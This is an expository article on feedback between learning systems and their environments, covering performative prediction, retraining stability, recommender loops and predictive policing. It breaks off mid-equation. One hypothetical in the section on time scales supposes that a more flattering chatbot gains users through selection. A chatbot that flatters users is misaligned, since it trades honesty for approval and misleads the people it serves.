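# Emergent behaviour of learning systems in feedback with their environment

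## Basic ideas about learning systems and feedback

A learning system is a system whose behaviour changes with data or experience. Spam filters, credit-scoring models, video recommenders and chatbots are all examples. The change may be in the system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in a memory it keeps between uses, or in its context (the material available to it during a single use, such as the earlier part of a conversation with a chatbot). The system's environment is everything outside it that its outputs can affect and its inputs come from, including people and other learning systems.

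Many of these systems influence the data they later receive. When a navigation app reports that a road is empty, drivers take it, which changes the next traffic count. If a system's outputs affect its later inputs, the system and its environment form a closed loop, and this influence is called feedback. Otherwise the loop is open, as in a test on a fixed dataset, where the model's answers cannot change later questions.

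An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, shows how feedback can change a machine's behaviour. A machine has a photoelectric cell among its inputs and a lamp among its outputs. At first no light from the lamp reaches the cell. Then someone sets up a mirror that reflects the lamp's light onto the cell. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its output now affects its input, so there is no reason to expect it to behave as before.

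### A loop with one variable

Suppose a service publishes a daily forecast of how many people, in thousands, will use a certain road or watch a certain video. It learns by the crudest possible rule, which is to repeat yesterday's count. People see the forecast and respond to it. If x(t) is the count on day t, and the response is a straight line, then

x(t+1) = a + b·x(t).

Here a is the number of people who would come if the forecast were zero, and b is the feedback strength, or gain, which measures how much of a small change comes back as a further change after one trip round the loop. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example for each sign of b. When a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely (b above zero). A forecast of light traffic draws cars onto the road, and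 a forecast of heavy traffic presumably keeps them off (b below zero).

With a = 1 and x(0) = 0 (an empty road or an unwatched video), four values of b give four kinds of motion.

| b | x(0) to x(5) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.938 | smooth settling towards 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688 | damped oscillation, closing in on 0.667 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368, 7.442 | runaway growth |
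| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488, 1.586 | growing oscillation around 0.455 |

A fixed point is a state that the loop maps to itself. Solving x = a + b·x gives x* = a/(1 − b), so all four loops have one: 2, 0.667, −5 and 0.455. Whether the loop ever gets there is a separate matter. Subtracting x* from both sides of the rule leaves

x(t+1) − x* = b·(x(t) − x*),

which means that every trip round the loop multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b. If b lies between −1 and 1 the distance shrinks, small disturbances die out, and the fixed point is stable. If b lies outside that range the distance grows. The constant a has no part in this. Put a = 10 and every number in the table becomes ten times as large, while the four patterns stay exactly as they were.

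Engineers have a general version of the rule for loops with many variables. The teaching notes *Signals and Systems* apply the same idea to an audio system, where the combined gain of the forward path and the feedback path has to stay below one. Otherwise the system squeals, as it does when someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

### Why the sign does not settle the matter

Feedback is positive when a change comes back with the same sign and negative when it comes back reversed. The sign alone does not determine whether a loop is stable, although people often take "positive" to mean unstable and "negative" to mean stable. In the table, the loop with b = 0.5 has positive feedback and settles, while the loop with b = −1.2 has negative feedback and swings ever more widely. In this loop, the sign of b determines whether the path stays on one side of the fixed point or jumps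 across it at each step, and the size of b determines whether the path converges to the fixed point.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) warn against the same confusion in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They add that some writers use "negative feedback loop" simply for a loop with bad results, and that saturation, a ceiling on how far a quantity can go, can hold a positive loop steady. They also write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. As stated, this does not fit the first row of the table, which is linear and has positive feedback but still settles. Part of the trouble is that the label depends on how one writes the loop down. Written as a rule for the daily change, the first row becomes x(t+1) − x(t) = 1 − 0.5·x(t), and the feedback looks negative. The loop settles either way, so it is safer to ask whether a loop settles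 than whether its feedback is positive or negative.

The last row of the table also contains a negative number of people, which is impossible. Real quantities have lower and upper limits. If the count cannot fall below zero, the sequence for b = −1.2 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on for ever. Starting at 0.5 leads to the same repeating sequence, because the swings widen until the count reaches zero, and then repeat. A repeating path that the loop settles into instead of a fixed point is called a limit cycle.

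Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion in which tiny initial differences grow until long-range prediction fails. Only a nonlinear response can produce it. Under the rule x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), for example, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 stay close together for a few steps, but after ten steps they have become 0.04 and 0.62. Several learners adjusting to one another can also behave chaotically.

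Delay is the time between an output and its return as an input. According to teaching notes from Brown University, every physical feedback path has some delay. A late correction responds to a state that may already have changed, so delay can destabilize a loop that would otherwise settle.

### Where the ideas come from

Engineers worked out much of the theory of feedback in the 1940s and 1950s. *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* recounts how, in the same years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his followers made feedback central to cybernetics, which covered automation, physiology, psychology and the behaviour of economies. Ashby, who belonged to this movement, asked in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) whether a strictly determinate machine can change its own internal organisation.

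Economists and sociologists had approached feedback through predictions that affect their own outcomes. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast, once published with authority, changes what people do and so makes itself wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes a definition in which the prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and the new behaviour then makes the false belief true. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail.

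Morgenstern thought his point made economic forecasting impossible. In separate 1954 papers, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon, argued that it need not. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of the argument, a function R gives the outcome for each published forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. At least one public forecast therefore comes true even though people react to it.

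This proves that a fixed point exists, but not that a forecaster will find it. With b = −1.2, a forecast of 0.455 would come true, but a forecaster who uses yesterday's count as today's forecast moves further from that value each day, unless the first forecast equals it.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a milder case with the same algebra. An event has probability p if nobody forecasts it, and a forecast p̂ changes the probability to α·p̂ + (1 − α)·p, where α lies between 0 and 1. This is the loop above with b = α. If α is below 1, a forecaster who keeps adopting the latest probability ends up at p. If α = 1, the probability always equals the forecast, so the forecaster stays at the first forecast, whatever it was.

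### What "emergent" means

The growing oscillation involves two parts, a forecaster that repeats the last count and a public whose count is 1 − 1.2 times the forecast. If the forecaster receives a count of 0.4 every day, it forecasts 0.4 every day, and if the public hears a forecast of 0.4 every day, 0.52 turn up every day. Neither part oscillates on its own, and the swings begin and grow only when the two are connected.

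Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the coupled whole that none of its parts shows in isolation. One can derive the oscillation in a line of algebra from the two parts and the connection between them. The derivation must include the connection, because the same two parts give runaway growth instead if the forecast passes through a wire that reverses its sign. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby concluded more generally that one cannot predict the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of its parts without also knowing the details of their coupling. He also thought that the idea of feedback loops stops being much use in systems with as few as four parts. If each part affects the other three, they form twenty circuits, and knowing the properties of all twenty still does not give complete information about the system.

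Wimsatt (1997) defends this modest sense of the word in *Aggregativity*. He holds that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, even if the parts can explain it. In *Emergence Made Ontological*, Huneman (2008) objects that definitions based on wholes and parts include too many ordinary properties. He would reserve the term for processes whose outcome can only be found by simulating them step by step. The objection is fair, since even the two-part oscillator qualifies under the modest sense. That sense is still the useful one for feedback, because the practical problem is that someone has examined the parts but not the connection between them, which can happen whether or not the algebra is easy.

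In writing about large language models, "emergent" has a different meaning. An ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that one could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers use this definition most. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example, a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

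Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. A follow-up study found that some of them become steady improvement when success is measured on a finer scale, but other researchers doubt that this holds generally. Krakauer and colleagues consider suddenness irrelevant to emergence, which they think requires a new, simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking each molecule.

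The study of feedback depends on whether a behaviour comes from a model alone or from its interaction with its environment. Three-digit addition is an ability of one model, so an open-loop test can measure it. The growing oscillation arises from the interaction between the forecaster and the public, so no open-loop test of the forecaster will reveal it, however large the forecaster is.

### Where a loop can enter a decision system

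Pagan and colleagues asked where feedback can enter a system that uses machine learning to make decisions about people. They start with the open-loop version, which has no feedback. A person comes forward from the population, and the system receives only measurements of the person's real characteristics, called features. A model fitted to past pairs of features and outcomes predicts the person's outcome, such as whether they will repay a loan, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then affect this chain at five places.

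| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who comes forward next time | non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | the person's real characteristics | recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | the measurements of the person | repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | the data for the next version of the model | a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |
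| Outcome | the result that the model predicts | a high interest rate, charged because of a predicted default, makes default likelier |

Several of these loops can run at once, and in lending all five can. Two of them also have a strategic variant, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial. If a college publishes its admission rule, applicants may study harder and become better qualified (an individual loop), or they may drill for the entrance test and only look better qualified (a feature loop).

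The model loop exists because nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the system's decisions determine which cases enter its training data. If new cases entered the data whatever the decision was, the data would still grow, but the system's choices would not shape them, and retraining alone would not close a loop.

A feedback loop can shrink a group of users or correct an error about them. In one of their simulations of a recommender with 1,000 users, people who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In another simulation, the recommender began by underestimating one group's interest, and the feature loop removed the error as new clicks came in. The response rules in these simulations are assumptions,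 so the results show what each kind of loop can do but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 24 papers, most of them about fairness, and it covers the cases in those papers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) discusses it again. The scheme was designed around one decision-maker and many people, and it fits some newer systems only loosely. When a language model is given text it generated earlier, the closest category is the feature loop, because the model's output has changed its next input. The scheme has no obvious place for several learning systems that respond to each other.

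### Three time scales

Loops also differ in how long one trip round them takes.

The fastest feedback loops run within a single use of the system, while its weights stay fixed, and each cycle may take seconds. For example, a language-model agent, a program in which the model takes actions as well as producing text, might write a note to a file, read it later and act on it. The agent's actions change its context, its memory or the state of the outside world, and its next action depends on these.

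The second time scale is set by retraining, when developers fit a new version of the model to data gathered while the old version was in use. One trip around the feedback loop takes as long as the interval between versions. This is the setting of performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change the outcomes or populations they predict.

The slowest loops run across whole populations of systems. Companies and users keep and copy some systems and drop others, so traits that help a system survive this selection become more common, even if no individual system learns anything. Suppose two chatbots start with equal numbers of users, and the more flattering one's user base grows by 10% a month relative to the other's. After two years it has about ten times as many users. The average conversation has become more flattering, even though nobody trained either chatbot to flatter more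 during that time.

Feedback strength, b, can differ between time scales in the same system. A recommender might settle within each session because b is 0.5 from one click to the next, yet drift further with every new version because b is 1.2 from one retraining to the next. Observing a session measures only the click-to-click value.

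## Retraining on data the model has influenced

When a model's predictions get worse, developers usually retrain it on the newest data. Sometimes the model itself has caused the decline, as when a lender's model leads it to charge high interest rates, which help cause the defaults that the next version learns from. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked whether repeated retraining in such cases ever stops being necessary, and their paper founded the theory of that name.

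### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's weights, or parameters. Once the model is in use, people react to it, and the data collected afterwards follow a distribution D(θ). The function D, called the distribution map, gives the distribution of data that each possible model would produce. It plays the same role as the public's response a + b·x in the forecasting loop, except that its output is a population of cases instead of one number. In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the map has no memory, meaning that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one used.

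A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a case z, for example by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ(t)).

A performatively stable model is a fixed point of this rule, so retraining on the data it has induced returns the same model. A performatively optimal model minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. θ appears twice in this average because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data that test them.

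An example from the same paper shows how the two can differ. A model forecasts an event with probability 0.5 + θ for one kind of case and 0.5 − θ for the other. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is the real difference between the kinds and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining follows θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.2·θ(t), which is the same one-variable loop as before. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the forecast for the first kind is 0.75, and the event happens 75% of the time.

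The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. It forecasts 0.833 for an event that happens only 76.7% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. Overstating the probability adds some error, but it also pushes the outcomes further from fifty-fifty, which makes them easier to predict. If someone deployed the optimal model and then retrained, the next θ would be 0.267, most of the way back to 0.25. Each round of retraining treats the data as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the new model would change them.

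Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is much easier to check, because a developer can test it by retraining once on the data the model has induced. To confirm that a model is optimal, a developer would have to know how every other model would have performed on the data that other model would have induced.

### The condition for settling

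In their main theorem, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1.

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the distributions they induce differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The other two constants describe the loss, which can be pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. β limits how fast the slope changes when a data point or the model moves, and γ is the bowl's least curvature, so a large γ means steep sides.

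The proof traces the effect of a change in the model through one round of retraining. If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the expected loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most ρ = εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most ρ, and if ρ is below 1, the distance to the stable model shrinks geometrically.

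In the one-variable forecasting loop with squared error, β/γ is 1 and ε is |b|, so the theorem reduces to the earlier condition that b lies between −1 and 1. In general, ρ is only an upper bound on the feedback strength, so a loop with ρ above 1 may still settle.

The theorem fails if any one of its assumptions is dropped. The most surprising case is a loss with no curvature. Suppose the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the population responds to the model with y = εθ. A positive θ makes y positive, and the best model for a positive y is θ = −1. That makes y negative, for which the best model is θ = 1. Because the loss is linear in θ, the best model depends only on the sign of y, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

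Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45% of them from people who had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) to ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. Each applicant shifted these features by ε times the weight the model gave them, in whichever direction lowered the applicant's predicted risk. These changes did not affect whether the applicant would repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, a large ε made the models oscillate.

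The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary in this simulation. With γ about 0.054 and β at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below a threshold of at most 0.027, and only one of the tested values, 0.01, met that condition. The team also tried a slower procedure, which moves the model one small step downhill on the loss each round. None of the tested values met the theoretical condition for that procedure, but it still converged when ε was small. The experiment did not measure how strongly real applicants respond, since ε was a setting of the simulation.

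In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel later simulated credit scoring with neural networks, which the original theorem does not cover. Their intuition is that retraining makes the model rely less on the features that applicants can manipulate.

In lending, the strength of the feedback can depend on how many applicants have scores near the approval cutoff. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a bank that lends to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, where getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of default by λ. A small move in the cutoff changes the decision only for applicants with scores between the old and new cutoffs, so the sensitivity is L = λB, where B is the greatest density of applicants at any score. With λ = 0.1, L is 0.1 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and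 0.5 if they are concentrated enough that B is 5.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use this to calculate how much more data conformal prediction needs under strong feedback. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance, say 90%, of containing the right one. Keeping that guarantee at a stable model takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback, where L measures the strength of the feedback. That is four times as much at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can keep the guarantee in every such environment without sometimes returning the set of all possible answers, which is useless. L is based on a different distance between distributions than ρ, so the two numbers are not the same, but both have a threshold at 1.

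### A loop with no stable model

In the cases so far, a small change in the model has produced only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of what can happen when it produces a large one. The model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

If any forecast below ½ makes the outcome 1 and any other forecast makes it 0, no model is stable under retraining. A first forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining moves the forecast to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining moves the forecast back to 0. The forecasts alternate forever, and each is as wrong as possible. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that some public forecast must come true doesn't apply here, because it requires the outcome to respond continuously to the forecast, and this response jumps from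 1 to 0 at ½. There is still an optimal model, a constant forecast of ½, whose squared error of ¼ is the lowest possible.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. They cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff were candidates for extra help, and the graduation rate jumped at that cutoff.

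The change in the population can still be gradual when the change for each person is abrupt. In the lending example, every applicant's prospects change abruptly at the cutoff, but moving the cutoff slightly affects few applicants, so the data change gradually. In the two-outcome example, everyone crosses the line at once, so the data change abruptly.

### Strong influence and a stable signal

The convergence theorem applies to models that have little influence on their data. On a video platform, the model's influence may account for most of the measured behaviour, since people mostly watch what the platform shows them. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyses a case in which retraining can converge even when the influence is large.

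Let f(x) be the predicted watch time of video x. Let f\*(x) be the stable signal, the part of the video's appeal that does not depend on the model, such as its quality. When the platform uses the model f, the average watch time of video x is

αf\*(x) + βf(x).

Here β is the feedback strength, which was b in the one-variable loop, and has nothing to do with the smoothness constant in ρ.

The platform retrains with a penalty on large predictions. For each video it picks the number a that minimises the average of (a − watch time)² + δa², where δ is the size of the penalty. If m is the average watch time, the derivative 2(a − m) + 2δa is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for m gives the update

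f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

Statisticians normally add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. In this loop, it also divides the feedback by 1 + δ each time the model is retrained. Each round then multiplies the deviation from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges exactly when |β| < 1 + δ.

If α = 1, β = 1.5, and the initial model predicts zero for everything, every later model is a multiple of f\*.

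| Penalty | Multiples of f\* in successive models | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | −2 |
| δ = 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156, 1.367 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. A fixed point still exists, at −2f\*. If the platform deployed that model, the average watch time would be f\* + 1.5·(−2f\*) = −2f\*, as predicted, so the model meets the definition of performative stability. But it ranks the best video last. It is also unstable in the ordinary sense, because retraining from −1.9f\* gives −1.85f\* and then −1.775f\*, further away each time. "Performatively stable" means only that a model is a fixed point of retraining, not that retraining leads there or stays nearby.

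With δ = 1 the models converge to 2f\*, which ranks the videos correctly but underestimates watch time. When the model predicts 2f\*, the actual watch time is f\* + 1.5·2f\* = 4f\*, twice the prediction. Hardt therefore claims only that retraining preserves the order of the videos.

The penalty also affects whether errors in the first model persist. Suppose the first model contains an error g, such as a bias toward long videos. Without a penalty, the model after t rounds is 2(1.5^t − 1)·f\* + 1.5^t·g. The error grows about as fast as the signal, so it keeps distorting the ranking. With δ = 1, the error shrinks by a quarter each round. A platform that needs only the ranking can instead rescale the whole model to a fixed size after every retraining. Hardt proves that this leads to the right ranking for any positive β, unless the model starts out exactly opposite to f\*.

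Hardt illustrates the result with a platform where clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality. Retraining still settles on quality eventually, but with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, an initial error takes 44 retrainings to fall below 1% of its original size.

The illustration also depends on the platform's influence being equally strong for every item. Hardt's equations allow β to vary from item to item, and the fixed point for each item is then αf\*(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)). Suppose video A has quality 1 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while video B has quality 0.8 and a feedback strength of 1.5, perhaps because its thumbnail works well when displayed prominently. With α = 1 and δ = 1, retraining converges to 0.67 for A and 1.6 for B, which puts the worse video on top. Videos on a real platform very likely differ in how they respond to promotion, so this condition limits the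 result more than the paper's abstract suggests.

The calculation also assumes that the model has unlimited data and can fit each video separately. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses, effects that change over time, and language models trained partly on generated text.

A penalty can also make other loops settle, though not always at a useful point. In the two-outcome example, a penalty of δ = 1.5 lowers the best forecast for an outcome of 1 to 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Because this is below ½, the outcome stays at 1 and the alternation stops, but the model keeps forecasting 0.4 for something that happens every time.

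### How hard it is to find a stable model

Retraining may fail to find a stable model even when one exists, as with −2f\*. A better method might succeed. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete for ρ just above 1, so no method is likely to work quickly in every case.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist, but the proof that it exists doesn't provide a fast way to find it. The standard illustration is a searcher who starts at one end of a path through an enormous network, can see only the next step, and must find another end. A problem in the class is complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a choice of strategies where no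 player gains by changing only their own. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

One construction shows that finding a stable model can be hard even when feedback is only slightly above the threshold. It uses a continuous map T, from models to models, whose fixed point is hard to find. The population responds to a model x with data centred on (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is a small number. With squared error, retraining sets the model equal to the centre of the data, so a stable model has to satisfy x = (1 − λ)x + λT(x). This simplifies to x = T(x), so finding a stable model means finding a fixed point of T. The centre of the data is always close to the model itself, and ρ exceeds 1 by at most λ times the sensitivity of T. The smaller λ is, the more precisely one has to find the stable model to solve the original problem.

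The point above 1 at which the problem becomes hard thus depends on the desired precision. If a model counts as stable when no other model could lower the loss on its data by more than 0.001, the problem is already hard for values of ρ up to about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for values of ρ extremely close to 1, exceeding it by an amount on the order of the fourth power of the precision. Another result, which does not rely on any unproved assumption about computation, is that in the worst case every method needs exponentially many rounds of fitting a model to the data that another model has induced.

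When each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, the problem stays hard even if the loss is a squared error and the response is linear, as it is in Hardt's model. This is because it is hard to work out which parameters end up at their limits. Without the limits, a linear response would leave only a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve.

These are all worst-case results. They show that for some populations no fast method would work, but they don't show whether a typical lender or video platform faces such a population. Increasing the penalty until ρ falls below 1 would restore convergence, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the equilibria worth finding, much as the forecast of 0.4 replaced any sensible forecast in the two-outcome example.

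### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by dropping the requirement of a single model. Their result relies on regret, a measure from online learning, where a learner picks a model and then sees some data in each of T rounds. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive, even data that depend on its choices. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret for any convex loss with bounded slopes.

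Suppose a no-regret algorithm has produced T models, and the developer draws one of them at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable up to the regret per round, meaning that no single model would do better by more than that amount on the data the mixture induces. In expectation, sampling errors cancel out, so the data induced by the mixture match the pooled data from the T rounds. The no-regret property limits how much better any single model could have done on that pool. The proof assumes nothing about how the population responds, so the response may be arbitrarily strong or abrupt. It may even depend on the whole history of earlier models, provided that stability is required of the sequence of models instead of the mixture.

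In the two-outcome example, retraining on all past data sets each forecast to the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts run

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ...

and close in on ½, which is also the optimal forecast. The plain alternation between 0 and 1 does not count as a stable mixture. Its squared error is 1 in every round, and a constant forecast of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same outcomes.

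This is consistent with the hardness result because the two results concern different kinds of solution. Anagnostides and colleagues look for a single model that is the best reply to the data it induces on its own. Farina and Perdomo look for a mixture of models that no single model beats on the data the mixture induces. In the two-outcome example, no such single model exists, but the mixture is easy to compute. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to find, but when every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the average of their play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium.

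Under the weaker requirement, the developer has to keep many models and choose between them at random, so two identical students might receive different predictions. The models that the algorithm produces may also never settle. Suppose that model and outcome are both points in a plane, and that the outcome always lies one unit from the centre, in a direction 45° further round than the model. Retraining on the latest data alone turns the model by 45° each time, so it returns to where it was after eight rounds. Retraining on all past data slows the turn in round t to about 1/t of a radian. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the model keeps circling for ever, and each circuit takes about 535 times as many rounds as the one before. The random mixture of these models is still as stable as the theorem guarantees.

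### Stable models with poor results

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem helps explain why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback. Whether it does depends on what counts as runaway. They assume that losses are bounded, and their results for particular algorithms keep the parameters within fixed limits, so the numbers cannot grow forever. In the forecasting loop with a = 1 and b = 1.5, if forecasts above 10 are forbidden, a forecast that starts at zero climbs to 10 and stays there. The outcome is then 16, and since 10 is the nearest forecast allowed, the model is performatively stable, but most people would still call this runaway feedback that stopped only because of the limit.

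Even a loop with weak feedback and a single stable model can settle on the worst model available. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 + 0.8·(p − 0.5) when the public forecast is p. Starting from a forecast of 0.9, retraining gives 0.82, 0.756, 0.705 and so on down to 0.5, the only stable forecast. Over the same rounds, the average squared error rises from 0.154 to 0.25, the highest possible in this loop. A constant forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.1, because it would make the event happen 90% of the time.

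Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. In this example the bound is 1.6, which is more than the whole range of possible forecasts, so it excludes none of them. Farina and Perdomo mention earlier work that also found stable solutions with the highest possible performative risk, and leave open which kinds of population make stable models optimal.

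Low performative risk is not always desirable either, because it measures only how well the model predicts. If a bank predicts that a group of borrowers will default, and charges them such high rates that nearly all of them do, its predictions will be almost perfect.

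## Loops that narrow the data a system learns from

A model can shape its future data without changing anyone's behaviour. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Pagan and colleagues put hiring and predictive policing in the same class. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, which then add new records from the places they visit. Training a language model on text from earlier models creates a similar loop, because the new model cannot learn from text that the earlier ones never produced.

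### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the policing loop with an urn model from probability theory. Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows which of two districts the incident was in. To place a patrol, the police draw a ball, send the patrol to that colour's district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

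Suppose that 100 patrols would find 11 incidents if sent to district A and 10 if sent to district B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 11/21 of them, or 52.4%, to A. In the urn model, A's share rises past this point. With 52.4% of patrols in A, every 100 patrols add on average 5.76 balls for A and 4.76 for B, so A gets 54.8% of the new balls. The difference in crime affects the records twice, because A has both more crime and more patrols. The new balls match the existing mixture only if one district already has all the balls, and A's share tends to 100%.

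The speed depends on how long the police keep old records. If they use only the incidents from the latest round of patrols, each round multiplies the ratio of A's records to B's by 1.1. From an even start, A's share passes 90% after 24 rounds and 99% after 49. If they keep everything, as in the urn, A's records grow by a factor of k^1.1 while B's grow by a factor of k. Starting from 100 records each, the average path is as follows.

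| B's records | A's records | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,259 | 55.7% |
| 10,000 | 15,849 | 61.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,511,886 | 71.5% |

A's share would reach 90% only after B's records had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The share still tends to 100%, but too slowly for any police force to get close. If the rates were 20 and 10 instead of 11 and 10, B's records would need to grow only by a factor of nine. Ensign and colleagues also link the severity of the runaway to the gap between the districts' crime rates.

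Chance matters more when the rates are close. If they are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The records then show a difference between the districts where none exists. A rule that sends every patrol to the district with the most records is worse, because the district that leads at the start stays ahead forever, even if it has less crime.

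Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to incidents in places where patrols were more likely to go. One way is to add a ball for an incident in A with a probability equal to B's share of the urn, and a ball for an incident in B with a probability equal to A's share. Suppose A has 90% of the balls. Of 100 patrols, 90 go to A and find 9.9 incidents on average, and 10 go to B and find 1. After the discount, an average of 0.99 balls are added for A and 0.9 for B, which matches the true incident ratio of 11 to 10. The ratio is the same at any other split, so A's share of the urn now tends to 52.4%. The method requires at least occasional patrols in every district, because weighting can't recover incidents that nobody recorded.

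Residents' reports of incidents also help, because they don't depend on where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway feedback but cannot remove it entirely without a correction. In the example, suppose that residents report 5.5 incidents in A and 5 in B each round, about as many as 100 patrols find, and that the police use only the latest round. A's share then settles at 54.7%. With a fifth as many reports, it settles at 63.4%.

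The runaway also rests on an assumption about patrols, which is that doubling the patrols in a district doubles the incidents they find. In the version that uses only the latest round, if r is the ratio of A's records to B's, then

log r(t+1) = log 1.1 + b·log r(t),

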